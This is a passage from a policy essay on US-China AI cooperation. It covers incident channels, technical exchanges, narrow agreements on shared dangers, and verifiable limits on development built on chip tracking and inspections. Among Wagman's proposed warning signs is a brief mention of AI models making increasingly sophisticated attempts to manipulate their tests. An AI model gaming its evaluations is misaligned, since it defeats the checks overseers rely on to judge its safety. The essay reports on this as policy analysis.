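The nuclear centers have survived very bad relations. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the notices the treaty required but said it would continue to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement. A channel for AI incidents might last longer if it did not depend on a broader AI agreement.

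### How much to attempt

An American can support some forms of cooperation without resolving all five doubts about Chinese sincerity. The table shows which doubts matter for each form.

| Form of cooperation | Do officials believe in the risk? | Do they mean the same risk? | Would they pay a cost? | Can they commit the state? | Would China keep its word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange | Hardly matters | Matters | Hardly matters | Hardly matters | Hardly matters |
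| Incident channel | Hardly matters | Matters | Matters a little | Matters | Matters |
| Narrow agreement on shared dangers | Matters for those dangers | Matters | Matters somewhat | Matters | Matters |
| Checked limit on development | Matters less if cheating is costly | Matters | Matters a great deal | Matters | Matters less if checks work |

Doubt about what a promise means affects every form of cooperation. Inspections can replace some of the trust a promise requires, but only after both sides have agreed on what it covers.

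#### No talks

Few people argue in print that the United States should refuse all talks, though the case is easy to make. China could use the meetings to ask for chips, learn about American methods and look responsible while changing nothing. Someone who finds all five doubts convincing might conclude that even talking would do more harm than good.

Jeannette Chu's answer is that Washington gathers information from talks too, which would hold even if every Chinese official involved were lying. But Chow reports that Chu also spoke of "how to exploit" China's vulnerabilities, which would hardly encourage Chinese officials to speak openly.

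The German Marshall Fund takes a position close to hers for a different reason. Welch expected little from the September summit but thought talks could lay the foundation for more serious coordination once the dangers became harder to ignore.

#### Technical exchange

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, want government experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks. The first topics would be cyberattacks, weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its precautions depend on what the other did, an idea of "parallel" action that MacCarthy and Schonander borrow from Sheehan. Chip controls, limits on open-weight models, and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

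These researchers see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a good example of cooperation without trust. Biden and Xi each had their own reasons for wanting humans, not AI, to decide whether to use the weapons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce this.

This proposal requires the least trust. Even if a Chinese delegation attended only out of curiosity or for prestige, the United States would lose little as long as its experts protected their methods. The two sides would still need to mean the same thing by "safety", or one might present its tests for pathogens and the other its political filters.

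An exchange this limited cannot achieve much, because both governments could compare tests every month and still release whatever they liked. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this for now, and think red lines and limits on release might follow once the two sides have built a minimum of trust.

#### Narrow talks on shared dangers

Xiao's proposal of 3 September 2026 goes further, since the two governments would agree on some rules. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's security studies centre, divides the risks into three groups: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced AI, and broader effects on society.

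Xiao puts misuse first, as the area with the clearest chance of early cooperation. The two countries could name kinds of infrastructure that need protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For malfunctions, Xiao wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly to compare tests, incident reports and release practices. Child protection and jobs might be the easiest subjects on which to show goodwill.

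Xiao criticises the US government for wanting to discuss shared risks while adding sanctions, and the Chinese government for asking for serious technical talks without having published a clear agenda for them. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a meeting, a request the US government ignored before the Shenzhen meeting.

An official who doesn't believe in superintelligence can still fear terrorists with AI, so the first doubt is much easier to overcome here. The doubt about authority is harder to overcome, because a promise not to attack power stations is worth little unless the intelligence services and armed forces on both sides accept it. Such a promise would also be difficult to check, because hackers hide whom they work for. The 2015 promise about commercial hacking gives Americans a reason to be wary.

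Experts in the unofficial dialogue that warned of decisions within minutes have also proposed rules for military AI that would put nuclear systems off limits and keep humans in control of consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. AsiaOne reports that Bessent argued after Shenzhen that competition over AI would not affect an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. This is plausible for nuclear weapons, where an accident would be a disaster for both countries. But a general who thought a faster, fully automatic cyberattack would win a war might not want to keep humans involved.

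#### A checked limit on development

Some Americans want to restrict the technology itself. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, favours agreements that would place "some constraints" on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He would also keep chip controls, so China would have to accept them along with the new constraints.

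Wagman's proposal, published on 15 September 2026, is meant to avoid a dispute over speed. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs and how to respond to them. The signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, specified kinds of work would slow or stop before anyone reached it.

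Wagman thinks the two countries need to agree about catastrophe but not about privacy, censorship or values. She wants to make cheating easy enough to detect, and the penalties heavy enough, that each country is better off keeping the agreement. In the worked example, detection would reduce a country's loss from being the only one to hold back, and a penalty would reduce its gain from being the only one to race, so the plan could work even for a government that badly wanted to win.

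She previously led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules in that field. The task force publicly lists countries with weak controls, which makes banks more cautious about dealing with them. There is no obvious equivalent of the banks to put pressure on the United States or China. Each could threaten the other with tariffs or export bans, but they already use both in other disputes.

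The warning signs would themselves cause disputes. No standard measure exists for the share of research that AI does, and a company under pressure could change how it calculates that share. The agreement would also have to specify whether a warning sign in one country requires both to stop work. If only the country where the sign appeared had to stop, the United States would usually have to stop first, because its models are ahead.

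American policy is a more immediate obstacle than doubts about Chinese reliability. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called there for joint work on safety but did not commit China to any limit. For now, an American who wants such a limit would first have to persuade the American president.

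### Checks in place of trust

Wagman concedes that "perfect verification is impossible." The more serious objection is that AI verification is too immature to support any limit. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues, who favour research on the subject, called methods for checking how computing hardware is used "nascent." They judged mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification to be severely underdeveloped for language models.

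Most proposals start with computing power, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips. One that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published in 2023 has three parts:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
3. The developer keeps a record of the training run. Inspectors later check that the record really produces the saved snapshots and that the run stayed within the agreed limit.

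All three parts have weaknesses. China makes some of its own chips and smugglers have brought in others, so a complete register may already be impossible. A chip's owner can try to tamper with it, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks of chip shipments as a backup. A limit on training would miss a company that found a more efficient method, or one that ran thousands of copies of a finished model to do research.

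Inspections can also reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to detect cheating often reveals enough to endanger a country that complies. An inspector who could reconstruct a training run might learn how to repeat it. An American laboratory that accuses Chinese companies of copying its models would be especially unwilling to let a Chinese inspector examine its training runs.

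Imperfect inspections can be enough when combined with other evidence of sincerity. In the worked example, an American starts with a 0.3 probability that the Chinese side is sincere. Inspectors who catch half of all cheating lower the threshold for restraint to 0.6, which is still above his estimate. A sacrifice by the Chinese side would raise his estimate to 0.72, but that is too low without inspections. With both, his estimate exceeds the threshold, so restraint is the better choice.

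Rivals can also develop ways to check a limit before they agree to it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but the US Senate held off approving it, partly because Americans doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 the Senate approved the treaty. Bucknall and colleagues cite the 1988 experiment as a precedent, and suggest using a shared research cluster to test ways to verify computing. American and Chinese engineers could use one to check a small, harmless training run, with no frontier model on the machines for either side to steal.
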